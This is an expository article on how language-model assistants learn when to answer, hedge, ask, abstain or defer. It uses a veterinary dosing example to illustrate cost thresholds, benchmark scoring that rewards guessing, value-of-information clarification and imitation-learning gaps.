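# Learning when AI assistants should answer, hedge, ask or defer

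## The responses an assistant can choose and how it learns to choose

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests and replies in ordinary language. Nearly all current assistants run on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. An assistant can answer a request directly, answer but express doubt, ask the user a question, decline, or hand the request to somebody else. Developers have to train the model to choose among these responses, just as they train it to translate or write code.

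Suppose a veterinary practice uses a language model to answer messages from pet owners. An owner writes that the vet prescribed a medicine at 5 mg per kg and asks how much to give her dog. She doesn't name the medicine or give the dog's weight. Staff can find both in the dog's chart, but the model receives only her message. The arithmetic is simple, but a 4 kg terrier needs 20 mg and a 40 kg shepherd needs 200 mg, so a guess can be wrong by a factor of ten. This case adapts a question from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models hold back when they should.

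### Five responses to one message

| Response | Meaning | At the message desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | Give a direct reply with no stated doubt | "Give her 100 mg." |
| Hedge | Give a reply and say how unsure it is | "100 mg if she weighs about 20 kg, but I'm guessing at her weight and could be far off." |
| Ask | Put a question to the user before replying | "How much does she weigh?" |
| Abstain | Decline to reply | "I don't know how much to give her." |
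| Defer | Pass the request to a person or system better placed to handle it | The message goes to a nurse, who opens the chart. |

Researchers classify these responses differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that refrains from answering directly as abstention, which can include a caveat, a clarifying question or "I don't know." *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes a spectrum from partial to full abstention. The grading instructions in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) separate refusing, asking and answering, and they count a reply as an answer even if it includes a clarifying question. Kirichenko and colleagues' definition could therefore count "Probably 100 mg, but how much does she weigh?" as an abstention, while the instructions in *Knowing but Not Showing* treat it as both an answer and a question.

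The owner can have the right dose a minute later if the model asks her a question, but she gets nothing if it abstains. A developer who sees only a score that merges the two responses can't tell which happened.

The discussion below does not cover refusals of harmful requests, which Wen and colleagues treat under the heading of human values.

### Three reasons not to simply answer

The model may lack the knowledge, perhaps because the medicine came on the market after the model's training data ends, or because the model has the facts muddled. Sometimes nobody has the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues keep a category for questions that would stay unanswerable however much detail the user added. In older work on classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "novelty rejection"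 for declining a case that looks too unlike anything in the training data.

The request may leave out something the answer depends on. Even a model with perfect knowledge of pharmacology can get the dose wrong if it doesn't know this dog's weight. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the same problem in classifiers, where more training data will not help if the input lacks a feature that determines the result. Kirichenko and colleagues further distinguish a missing fact about the situation, such as the weight, from an unclear intention, such as whether the user wants the amount per dose or per day. The assistant can often resolve either by asking the user.

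An assistant can also defer to someone better placed to answer. The model's confidence alone doesn't determine whether there is such a person. Even when a model is fairly sure of an answer about a dog, a nurse with the dog's chart may be surer. But the nurse may be no better placed than a very unsure model if the answer depends on the dog's current weight and the chart only records its weight as a puppy. The owner is then the best person to ask, if she has scales.

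The dog message involves both a missing fact and a better-placed colleague, so asking and deferring are both sensible, and the choice depends on the drawbacks of each. The model should also consider why it is uncertain, rather than treat its uncertainty as a single quantity. In *Vision*, a paper on home assistants that act unprompted, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue that two actions with the same predicted chance of pleasing the user can call for different behaviour. The assistant might go ahead if the prediction rests on this user's own history, but only make a suggestion if it rests on what other people tend to like. A temporarily unreliable sensor would be a reason to wait. The paper reports no experiment, but the same reasoning applies to the dog message. The model might have a 50% chance of being right because it only half-remembers a drug or because it doesn't know the dog's weight,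 and the owner's reply would resolve only the second uncertainty.

Systems that plan, call tools and take many steps face the same choice, and an early mistake affects every later step. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) survey these systems in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They ask when such a system should "defer, re-plan, ask, or stop", and they too conclude that one confidence number is not enough.

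### How a language model learns a response

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The resulting model writes "I don't know" about as often as people did in similar contexts, which has little to do with whether the model can answer correctly.

The next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are responses that a person has written or chosen for the model to imitate. At the message desk, a demonstration is a nurse's reply to a past message, and training makes the model more likely to give that reply to that message. Researchers call this behaviour cloning when the model learns only from the demonstrator's responses, without any score for how those responses turned out.

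In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from people's preferences between responses, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a typical training sequence that starts with demonstrations, then uses human feedback, and then uses automatically checkable rewards.

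Each of these stages changes the model's policy, the rule that maps a situation to a response. A policy doesn't have to be learned. A receptionist could write one on a card, such as "Ask for the weight whenever a message mentions mg per kg and gives no weight", and it might work very well for that one type of message.

Developers who want to teach the choice among the five responses have three sources of training signal:

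- Demonstrations record what a person would do. A nurse who has read the chart simply writes "60 mg", however, and a model that copies her learns to produce a number without a weight.
- Logged choices record what happened in real use. A log holds what the system showed or did and how the user reacted: the owner typed in the weight, say, or gave up and telephoned. It holds nothing about how she would have reacted to a different response.
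- Scored outcomes attach a number to each response, for instance credit for a correct dose and a small charge for every question. Anything the designer left out of the score has no influence.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training does not teach this choice as a by-product. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each training stage. Compared with the pretrained model, the later stages held back more often when they should, except on questions whose context lacked a necessary fact, such as the dog message. The last stage, which used automatically checkable rewards, made the models hold back less often. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did 24% worse on average than their counterparts without it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Still, the result makes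 sense, because a model rewarded for correct final answers gets no reward for asking a good question.

*Knowing but Not Showing* reports that language models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask about them. So besides noticing that a detail such as a weight is missing, a model needs a policy for acting on that.

### From rejecting characters to judging one's own knowledge

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to answer is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, some of which are hard to identify because of worn print and noisy equipment. Chow treated reading as a statistical decision, in which the designer assigns a loss to each consequence in advance and then finds the rule with the lowest expected loss. The rule now known as Chow's is usually dated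 to a later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which also relates the error rate to the rejection rate. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule compactly. The machine chooses the most probable class but rejects the case if that probability falls below a threshold, which depends on the relative losses from an error and a rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives essentially the same rule.

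Chow's rule needs reliable probabilities, which usually means that they must be calibrated. Of all the answers a model gives at 80%, about 80% should be correct. The rule also allows only one alternative to answering. That was reasonable for a character reader, since a rejected character could go to a clerk, but for the message desk it combines asking, abstaining and deferring into a single option.

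Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* treats asking as an option of its own. It sets out twelve principles for programs that may act on a user's behalf and illustrates them with LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook. LookOut read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, it did nothing; if middling, it asked; and if high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it could not work out the day, it showed the whole week, which comes close to hedging. Unlike Chow's work, where the uncertainty was about the identity of a character, LookOut dealt with uncertainty about what the user wanted.

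LookOut also learned from logged choices. Its makers first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. After that, if the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading a message, the program stored that message as relevant. It would have stored a false example if the user had opened the calendar for an unrelated reason.

Methods for handing cases to a person came later. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) observed that rejecting a case rarely settles it, because someone still has to decide. In their example, a model that screens for melanoma is poor at spotting the unpigmented kind. Under Chow's rule, it should pass such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient does better with the model's uncertain guess. Their method, learning to defer, therefore trains the model on its own errors on the cases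 it keeps and the doctor's errors on the cases it passes on. Rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the doctor's expected error is the same on every case. Madras and colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers, because real records of such decisions are hard to get.

All of this requires an estimate of how likely the model is to be right, and it is not obvious how to get one from a model that writes free text. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, which they call P(IK), for "I know". The models learned to do this well on familiar kinds of question. On new kinds, the predictions still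 had some power to separate what the model knew from what it didn't, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the researchers gave the model relevant source material. The message desk needs a signal that does this, because an assistant that has to ask about a dog ought to be able to answer once the dog's chart is pasted in.

### The right response depends on the model

The choice among the five responses has no single target that is good for every model, unlike most behaviour that models are taught. A sound translation of a French sentence, for example, is worth imitating whichever model is learning, and the translator doesn't need to know anything about that model.

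*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of why a demonstration of a clarifying question can help one model more than another. It defines world ambiguity as the number of correct answers a question has, and model ambiguity as the number of those answers a given model can produce. For example, if a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that can give both answers should recognize that the user could mean either film. Tang, Tomov and colleagues argue that a model that can answer only for the 2016 film has no other reading it can act on. A demonstration that asks "Which film?" therefore teaches the first model something it can use, but teaches the second to ask a question whose answer may not help it. On AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous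 questions, more capable models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

I would not take this as far as they do if "act on" includes deferring. A model might know that there are two films but know the cast of only one. Their definition counts only the readings a model can answer, so this model's ambiguity would be one. Asking which film the user means could still help, because a user who means the 1967 film could then go to a search tool instead of getting the wrong name.

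Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. When the researchers swapped the training data, they found a small advantage in training a model on what it knew itself. Much of what a model learns from this training may therefore be how hard a question is in general, and labels for that can be reused across models. The rest has to come from testing the model in question.

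In the dog example, the right response depends more on what the model can access than on what it knows. If the model is given permission to open charts, the right response to the owner changes from asking a question to giving a dose, even though the model itself has not changed. A training label such as "ask" is therefore correct only for a particular model with particular information available to it, and a developer who changes either has to check the labels again.

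## Setting the costs of errors, questions and handovers

Two veterinary practices could use the same model with the same access to charts and still want different responses from it, if one has a nurse free all afternoon and the other has a long queue for every message the model passes on. Before anyone can train or test a model to choose between responses, someone has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with a question, a handover or no reply.

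### When answering beats abstaining

Take just two responses, answering and abstaining, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, score a right answer at 1 − τ, a wrong answer at −τ and an abstention at 0, where τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. The expected score for answering is

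p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has a better expected score when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above the threshold τ. With τ at 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85, so the model has to be right more than 85% of the time to average above 0. This is Chow's rule, except that the developer states the threshold and the losses follow from it. Both versions need a reliable estimate of p.

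*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same rule on a different scale. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses τ/(1 − τ). A later paper by the same four researchers, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), mostly uses a third scale, on which errors score 0 and abstaining earns partial credit.

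| Scale | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering minus abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terven and colleagues | 1 − τ | 0 | −τ | p − τ |
| Error penalty (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) | 1 | 0 | −τ/(1 − τ) | (p − τ)/(1 − τ) |
| Credit for abstaining (Kalai and colleagues, 2026) | 1 | τ | 0 | p − τ |

Dividing Terven and colleagues' scores by 1 − τ gives the error-penalty scale, and adding τ to them gives the credit scale. Neither operation changes which response scores higher on a question. An error penalty of L corresponds to a threshold of L/(1 + L), so thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds.

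The scales stop being interchangeable when a developer averages over questions with different thresholds. One mistake at a threshold of 0.9 weighs as much as nine mistakes at 0.5 on the error-penalty scale, but less than two on Terven and colleagues' scale.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This is the rule above with τ at zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. At least one answer must have some chance of being right, so giving it has an expected score above zero, while abstaining always scores zero. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

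The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, can give some, though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and which version of a model to release, so the scores encourage guessing even if nobody trains the model on the tests. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's own account of the work, says that evaluations do not directly cause false statements, but that most of them encourage guessing.

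The 2026 paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

Kalai and colleagues then tested how the scoring affects a developer's decision. They added a simple safeguard to four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. With the safeguard, the model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer judging by accuracy would drop the safeguard. When each error carried a penalty of 1, the same responses scored 0.52 with the safeguard and 0.43 without it.

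Their proposed remedy is to print the scoring in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when guessing is free and hold back when errors are expensive. With open rubrics, the safeguard improved the score of all four models at every penalty they tried, including zero. (At zero the comparison isn't quite like for like, because there the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.)

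However, telling a model the costs did not make it act on them. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. These were the leading models of late 2025, and newer ones may respond better to stated costs. Developers can also train a model to take the costs as an input.

For an assistant that can do more than answer or abstain, a larger gap in this work is that the scoring has only three outcomes. The 2025 paper calls this "a false trichotomy" and lists hedging and asking questions among its omissions. It also leaves out requests whose correct reading depends on something the user hasn't said, such as a question about phones from someone who means landlines.

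### A worked example with all five responses

The same arithmetic works for every response once each has a payoff. Suppose the owner at the message desk adds that her dog is a cocker spaniel. Based on the breed's usual weight, the model gives its dose an 85% chance of being right. The payoffs in this table are invented.

| Response | Invented payoffs | Value for any p | Value at p = 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
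| Answer | 1 if right, −4 if wrong | 5p − 4 | 0.25 |
| Hedge | 0.7 if right, −1 if wrong | 1.7p − 1 | 0.445 |
| Ask | −0.2, then an answer with a 95% chance of being right | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Defer | −0.5, then a person who is right 98% of the time | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hedged answer is worth less when it is right because the owner still has to check it, and it does less damage when it is wrong because she has been warned. Asking has the highest value, at −0.2 + 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.55. The value of deferring is calculated the same way.

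Now suppose she asks whether the tablets can go with food, and the model's confidence in its answer is 85% because its information about the drug is patchy. The owner can't supply what is missing. Asking her a question would subtract 0.2 without raising that confidence, so the best option afterwards would be to hedge, for a total of 0.245. Hedging at once is worth 0.445, more than any other option, so the best response changes even though p is still 0.85.

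Setting the values equal in pairs gives the cut-offs:

| Situation | Best response as p rises |
| --- | --- |
| The user can settle the doubt | Ask below 0.91, answer above |
| The user can't, but a colleague is available | Defer below 0.82, hedge from 0.82 to 0.91, answer above |
| The user can't, and there is no colleague | Abstain below 0.59, hedge from 0.59 to 0.91, answer above |

If answering and abstaining were the only choices, a penalty of 4 for an error would put the threshold for answering at 0.80. Adding the option to hedge or ask raises the threshold for a direct answer to about 0.91, even though the penalty is the same. So a developer who tunes a threshold for answering or abstaining and later trains the model to ask questions must recalculate it.

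When the user can settle the doubt, hedging is never the best choice, but the margin is small. Answering and hedging are equally good at about 0.909, where each is worth 0.545, slightly less than the 0.55 for asking. If a question cost 0.21, hedging would be best in a narrow range. The numbers are invented, so a result this close should not be given much weight.

The penalty for errors matters more. Suppose the penalty for a wrong dose is 12 instead of 4, and for a hedged wrong dose 3 instead of 1. At p = 0.85, asking is now worth 0.15 and deferring 0.24, so the model should pass the message to the nurse even though the owner could have supplied the weight. Deferring becomes better than asking once the penalty for a wrong dose exceeds 9, because the nurse's higher accuracy (98%, against 95% after asking) then outweighs the extra 0.3 deducted for the nurse's time.

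One simplification is that the value of asking doesn't depend on p. In real conversations it does, because some replies are useless and the model has to fall back on what it already thought. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) includes such replies in a study of simulated robots that have just failed at a task. The robot can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. Measured in retries, the right repair costs 1, the wrong repair costs 10 more, and a question costs 3. The person gives the true cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful reply 15% and a wrong cause 5%.

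Acting then has an expected cost of 11 − 10p, and asking 6 − 1.5p, so the robot should ask when p is below about 0.59. If a question costs 1, the cut-off rises to 0.82. If it costs 6, the cut-off falls to 0.24, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask. Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to openly available models that take both images and text, and stated the costs. Changing the cost of a question fourfold did not change how often the models asked.

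### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much learning something before acting is expected to improve the result. In the spaniel case, the model's best option without asking is to hedge, which has an expected score of 0.445. With the owner's reply, it can answer with 95% confidence, which raises the expected score to 0.75 before the penalty for asking. The value of the information is the difference, 0.305, which exceeds the penalty of 0.2, so the model should ask. In the case of the tablets and food, the value is zero.

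The value of information differs from how much a reply would reduce uncertainty. Suppose every dog under 25 kg gets one tablet. Asking whether the spaniel weighs 12 kg or 14 kg would remove uncertainty about the dog, but the question has no value because the owner would get the same instructions either way. Before subtracting the cost of asking, the value of information can't be negative for a model that reads the reply correctly and then picks the best response, because the model can always respond as it would have without asking.

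Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn this into a procedure called REVOIR, which needs no additional training. In their question-answering experiment, it works like this:

1. A language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user wants and rates how well each fits the conversation. The ratings become weights.
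2. The model drafts an answer. It estimates how well the draft would serve the user under each hypothesis and takes the weighted average.
3. It drafts five questions. For each question it simulates the reply a user would give under each hypothesis, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that.
4. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply. If the best question still comes out ahead of answering now, the assistant asks it. Otherwise it answers.

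(The paper uses "value of information" for the whole expected reward after the reply. The improvement is that figure minus the reward for acting now.)

A user who gets a wrong answer can often correct it, so answering can serve the same purpose as asking a question. Earlier methods mostly assumed that a conversation ends when the assistant answers. REVOIR instead accounts for corrections by adding a term to the value of acting. This term is the chance of a correction multiplied by its net benefit, which is the expected reward after the correction minus the effort of writing it. REVOIR estimates the chance as one minus the weight of the leading hypothesis.

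In the invented example, suppose that a wrong first answer does no harm and that the user's effort in correcting it counts as a loss of 0.3. The second attempt is final and right 95% of the time, so it is worth 0.75, or 0.45 after subtracting that effort. At p = 0.85, answering first is then worth 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.45, or about 0.92. Asking first is worth about 0.77, even with the same chance to correct afterwards. The cut-off below which the model should ask falls from 0.91 to about 0.59.

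That only holds if the user can recognise the mistake in time. Someone who wanted the voice of the snake in the 1967 *Jungle Book* will notice if the answer is about the 2016 film. The dog's owner can't tell that 100 mg is wrong, and she may already have given it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with another language model playing the user. Direct answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.49 out of 1. REVOIR scored 0.54 with about two questions per conversation and 0.55 with between five and six, so most of the benefit came from the first couple of questions. These gains are better judged against 0.62 than against 1, since 0.62 was the score of a model that saw the reference answer and put it in its own words.

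When the simulated user could correct answers, REVOIR scored 0.56 to 0.57 with two to four clarifications, counting both questions and corrections. It was the only method that needed fewer clarifications in this setting than when the first answer was final. A variant that chose questions by how much uncertainty they removed had a slightly higher best score than REVOIR, 0.58 against 0.57, but needed 6.9 clarifications instead of 3.6.

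On a second test, in which a simulated household robot cooks for someone with unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many. REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by about six percentage points.

I would be careful about applying these results to the message desk. The simulated user knew exactly what it wanted, and REVOIR's hypotheses are about what the user means, so they don't cover a model's incomplete knowledge of a drug. The question-answering test also applies no penalty to a message until it exceeds a word limit, so "How much does she weigh?" would carry none, however much the interruption annoys the owner. A wrong final answer earns about zero, with no further penalty. The general definition allows one, and a developer working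 on doses would need to add it.

### Who sets the costs

The person who writes a test can set its penalties. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but they consider that impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that a stated threshold allows objective grading even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

This is of limited help to an assistant in use because, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, people rarely put a confidence threshold in their requests. The stakes can also vary widely. In the paper's example, making up the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than making up the capacity of a lift.

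Developers' written norms for their models could in principle fill the gap. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, describe the company's norm as only a vague ranking, in which a correct answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. This rules out right-or-wrong scoring, which treats no answer and a wrong answer as equally bad, but it is consistent with any error penalty above zero. The model should answer once it is 1% sure if the penalty is 0.01, but only once it is 99% sure if the penalty is 99. The ranking also doesn't cover whether asking the user a question is better or worse than giving a hedged answer.

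So whoever deploys the assistant has to set the costs, which fall on different people. Questions take up the owner's time, so it makes sense to let her limit how many she gets, much as REVOIR lets users set their word limits. The practice pays for the nurse. A wrong dose harms the dog, and an owner in a hurry shouldn't be able to lower the penalty for that by saying she dislikes questions.

Few vets could say how many points to deduct for a wrong dose, but they could probably say how sure they would want to be before giving a dose without checking. If the answer is 95%, the penalty is 0.95/0.05, or 19. It also helps to compare the penalties with each other. In the worked example, one wrong answer is as bad as twenty questions or eight handovers. A vet who would rather have the model ask fifty questions than get one dose wrong needs a higher penalty for errors or a lower one for questions.

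## Checking what the human knew that the model cannot see

Behaviour cloning only copies the nurses' replies, so it ignores all of these penalties. Even if a practice set a penalty for every error and question and trained a model on thousands of correct replies, the model could still invent doses, because the nurses had read charts that the model was not given.

### Copying someone who knows more, or less

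People ask questions when they lack information, so how often a demonstrator asks depends on what she knows. A model that copies her learns to ask as often as she did. If she had information the model lacks, it asks too rarely and states things it has no basis for. If she had less information than the model, it asks for details it already has or replies "I don't know" when it could answer.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument about factual knowledge in a 2023 talk covered by the news site The Decoder. In his example, the training data pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, "Solo". This teaches a model that learned about the film in pretraining to state what it has learned, but teaches a model that didn't to produce a title anyway. The people who write such examples usually can't tell which effect they will have, because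 they don't know what the model has already learned. Schulman also described the reverse problem, where training leads a model to withhold information.

*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) describes what a model might learn from being trained on an answer it didn't know. It may memorise that question and answer, which does no harm and little good. Or it may learn to answer such questions in general, which for this model means making things up. Goldberg applied the same reasoning to training a publicly available model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because the two models know different facts, the weaker model learns to invent answers that the stronger one knew, and may also learn to decline questions that it could have answered but the stronger one couldn't.

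In the comments on Goldberg's essay, one reader pointed to OpenAI's published results for InstructGPT, an early assistant. The version trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than either the pretrained model or the version that went on to reinforcement learning. So cloning can reduce invention overall, and Goldberg's argument is better read as explaining why some invention remains than as predicting that it must rise. Other readers argued that fine-tuning can add the missing fact if it updates the whole network. That may well work for a film title, but it can't work for the weight of the next dog whose owner writes in, because no training set contains it.

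The reverse problem can occur when the model has information that the human lacked. Suppose a receptionist writes the demonstrations without access to the charts, and the practice later gives the model that access. She always asked for the dog's weight, so the model asks too, even when the weight is in its input. It may then ignore the chart when it replies, because her replies never depended on one. This is less dangerous than inventing doses, but it wastes the owner's time, and a developer may wrongly conclude from it that the model can't read charts. A model can have both faults if its demonstrators had more information than it does about the dogs but less about the drugs.

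A mismatch can also arise when the human and the model see the same facts. Suppose the nurse and the model both know that a dog weighs 12.4 kg and needs 0.15 mg per kg. Either can use a calculator, which lowers the score by 0.02 points on the scale from the worked example. A wrong dose scores 5 points less than a right one, so the calculator is worth using for anyone who gets more than 0.4% of such sums wrong. A nurse who gets 0.1% wrong is right to skip it, but a model that copies her and gets 3% wrong loses 0.15 points per sum on average to save 0.02. If the model is better at arithmetic than the nurse it copies, it will use the calculator too often instead. Giving the model more of the nurse's information can't fix this, because it already has all of it.

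### How a hidden fact becomes a guess

Let h be whatever the person saw and the model can't see, such as the weight on the chart. For a given message, a model that has cloned its demonstrations perfectly takes each action with probability

P(action) = Σ P(action | h) P(h)

The sum runs over the possible values of h. P(action | h) is how often the person takes that action when she sees h, and P(h) is how often h occurs with this kind of message.

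Suppose the dogs in question weigh 8, 12 or 20 kg, equally often. At 5 mg per kg, the staff answer 40, 60 or 100 mg, always correctly. The copy then answers 60 mg with probability 0 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 1/3, and each of the other two doses is equally likely. It never asks a question, because the staff never do, whatever the chart shows. The copy is therefore right one time in three. With the payoffs from the worked example, its replies are worth 5 × 1/3 − 4 = −2.33 on average, compared with 0.55 for asking and 0 for abstaining.

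Drawing an action from P(action) gives the same results as drawing a weight from P(h) and then doing what the nurse would do if she had read that weight on the chart. The copy therefore acts as though it had looked the weight up. The owner can't tell from the reply that it hadn't, because "Give her 60 mg" is what a nurse with the chart would have written.

Adjusting the data or the settings doesn't change much. If 20% of the dogs weigh 8 kg, 30% weigh 12 kg and 50% weigh 20 kg, a copy that draws its replies at random is right 38% of the time. Making it always give the most likely reply raises this to 50%, but it still never asks. If one chart in ten lacks a weight and the nurses ask for it in those cases, the copy also asks in one conversation in ten, but at random, because it can't see which charts lack the weight. More demonstrations only bring the copy closer to these proportions.

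A developer gets no warning of this. If the nurses relied on ten facts and the model receives nine, the model guesses the tenth. It predicts the doses badly during training, but those errors don't stand out because it also predicts many other words badly for reasons unrelated to missing facts.

### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove a general version of this result. They write f(s) for what the learner observes when the full state of the world is s. The policy that best imitates the teacher is then

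π_IL(o) = E[π_teach(S) | f(S) = o]

For each observation o, the learner averages what the teacher would do over all the states that look like o to the learner. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between the teacher's policy and the learner's the imitation gap. A bigger network would not close the gap, because the proof already assumes that the learner can represent any policy based on its observations.

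In their main example, Poisoned Doors, an agent chooses among N doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the agent has to discover by trial and error. The others open freely. One of these, chosen at random each time, holds a prize of 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher knows where the prize is and goes straight to it. An agent that copies the teacher opens one of the N − 1 free doors at random, for an expected reward of −2(N − 3)/(N − 1). With four doors this is −2/3, and the agent finds the prize one time in three, as often as the copy at the message desk finds the right dose. Since the agent doesn't know where the prize is, it would do better to learn the code and get 1 every time.

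The coded door is like a clarifying question. It is the best choice for someone who lacks the information but wastes time for someone who has it, so the demonstrators never use it. Rewards can't easily correct the copied policy afterwards, because the agent first has to unlearn it and then enter the right code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long. Weihs and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does strictly worse in this example when it starts from the copied policy than when it starts from scratch. A model is much more likely to ask about a dog's weight by chance than to guess a long code, but if it never asks, it still can't be rewarded for asking.

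They also give an example in which an agent that copies its teacher doesn't search for information it needs. The agent starts in the middle of a line with the goal at one end, and can see only nearby squares. The teacher can see the goal and walks to it. The copying agent averages the teacher's actions over the two possible goal locations, so it steps left or right with equal probability until one end comes into view. A sensible agent would pick a direction, keep going, and turn round if the goal wasn't there. If the line extends ten squares each way and the agent can see one square ahead, the copying agent needs about 91 steps on average to reach the goal and the sensible agent needs 19.

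### When copying still works

A model can sometimes match a human demonstrator's results by copying them, even when the human knew facts that the model cannot see. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an exact test for whether this is possible, using a causal diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second.

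In their example, drones film a motorway from above, and a developer wants to use the recordings to learn when a car should accelerate. The recordings show the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the drivers also reacted to. In a simplified version where every variable is 0 or 1, the drivers always earn a reward of 1. A policy that perfectly reproduces how they behaved at each position and speed earns 0.5, no better than tossing a coin.

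The test starts by deleting the arrows that lead out of the action. The diagram passes if the learner can see a set of facts that, when held fixed, leaves no connection between the action and the outcome. A learner that copies how the person acted given those facts will then get the person's results. If the diagram fails, it can't guarantee that copying will work, although Zhang and colleagues show that the particular numbers in the data sometimes still make it possible. The simplest passing case is when the learner sees everything that influenced the person's choice.

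In practice, a hidden fact is a problem if it influences both what the person did and how well it turned out. If the tail light had affected the drivers' behaviour but not the reward, copying them from positions and speeds alone would have been fine. At the message desk, nurses may write shorter replies at night. The model can't see the staff rota, but this doesn't matter because the rota doesn't affect the right dose. For dosing questions, the dog's weight is a problem because it affects both the nurse's reply and which reply is right.

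Someone has to draw the diagram, and if they forget to include that the staff look at charts, a task will pass the test when it shouldn't. The test also covers only a single action. Dosing fails it, but a model that asks for the weight before answering can do nearly as well as the nurse, although it can't learn to do this by copying her.

Sometimes the missing information emerges during the interaction. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies when a learner can use that information to catch up with the expert. In its simplest example, one of five levers is correct for a whole episode. The expert knows which one and nearly always pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but after each pull it gets a sometimes-wrong signal about whether that lever was correct. With enough pulls, it should be able to work out which lever is correct.

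Behaviour cloning often fails even here. For some error rates, the copy picks a lever at random and pulls it forever, so after 2,000 pulls it is right in only one episode in five. This happens because the lever the expert had just pulled in the demonstrations was probably correct, and the copy treats its own last pull as the same kind of evidence.

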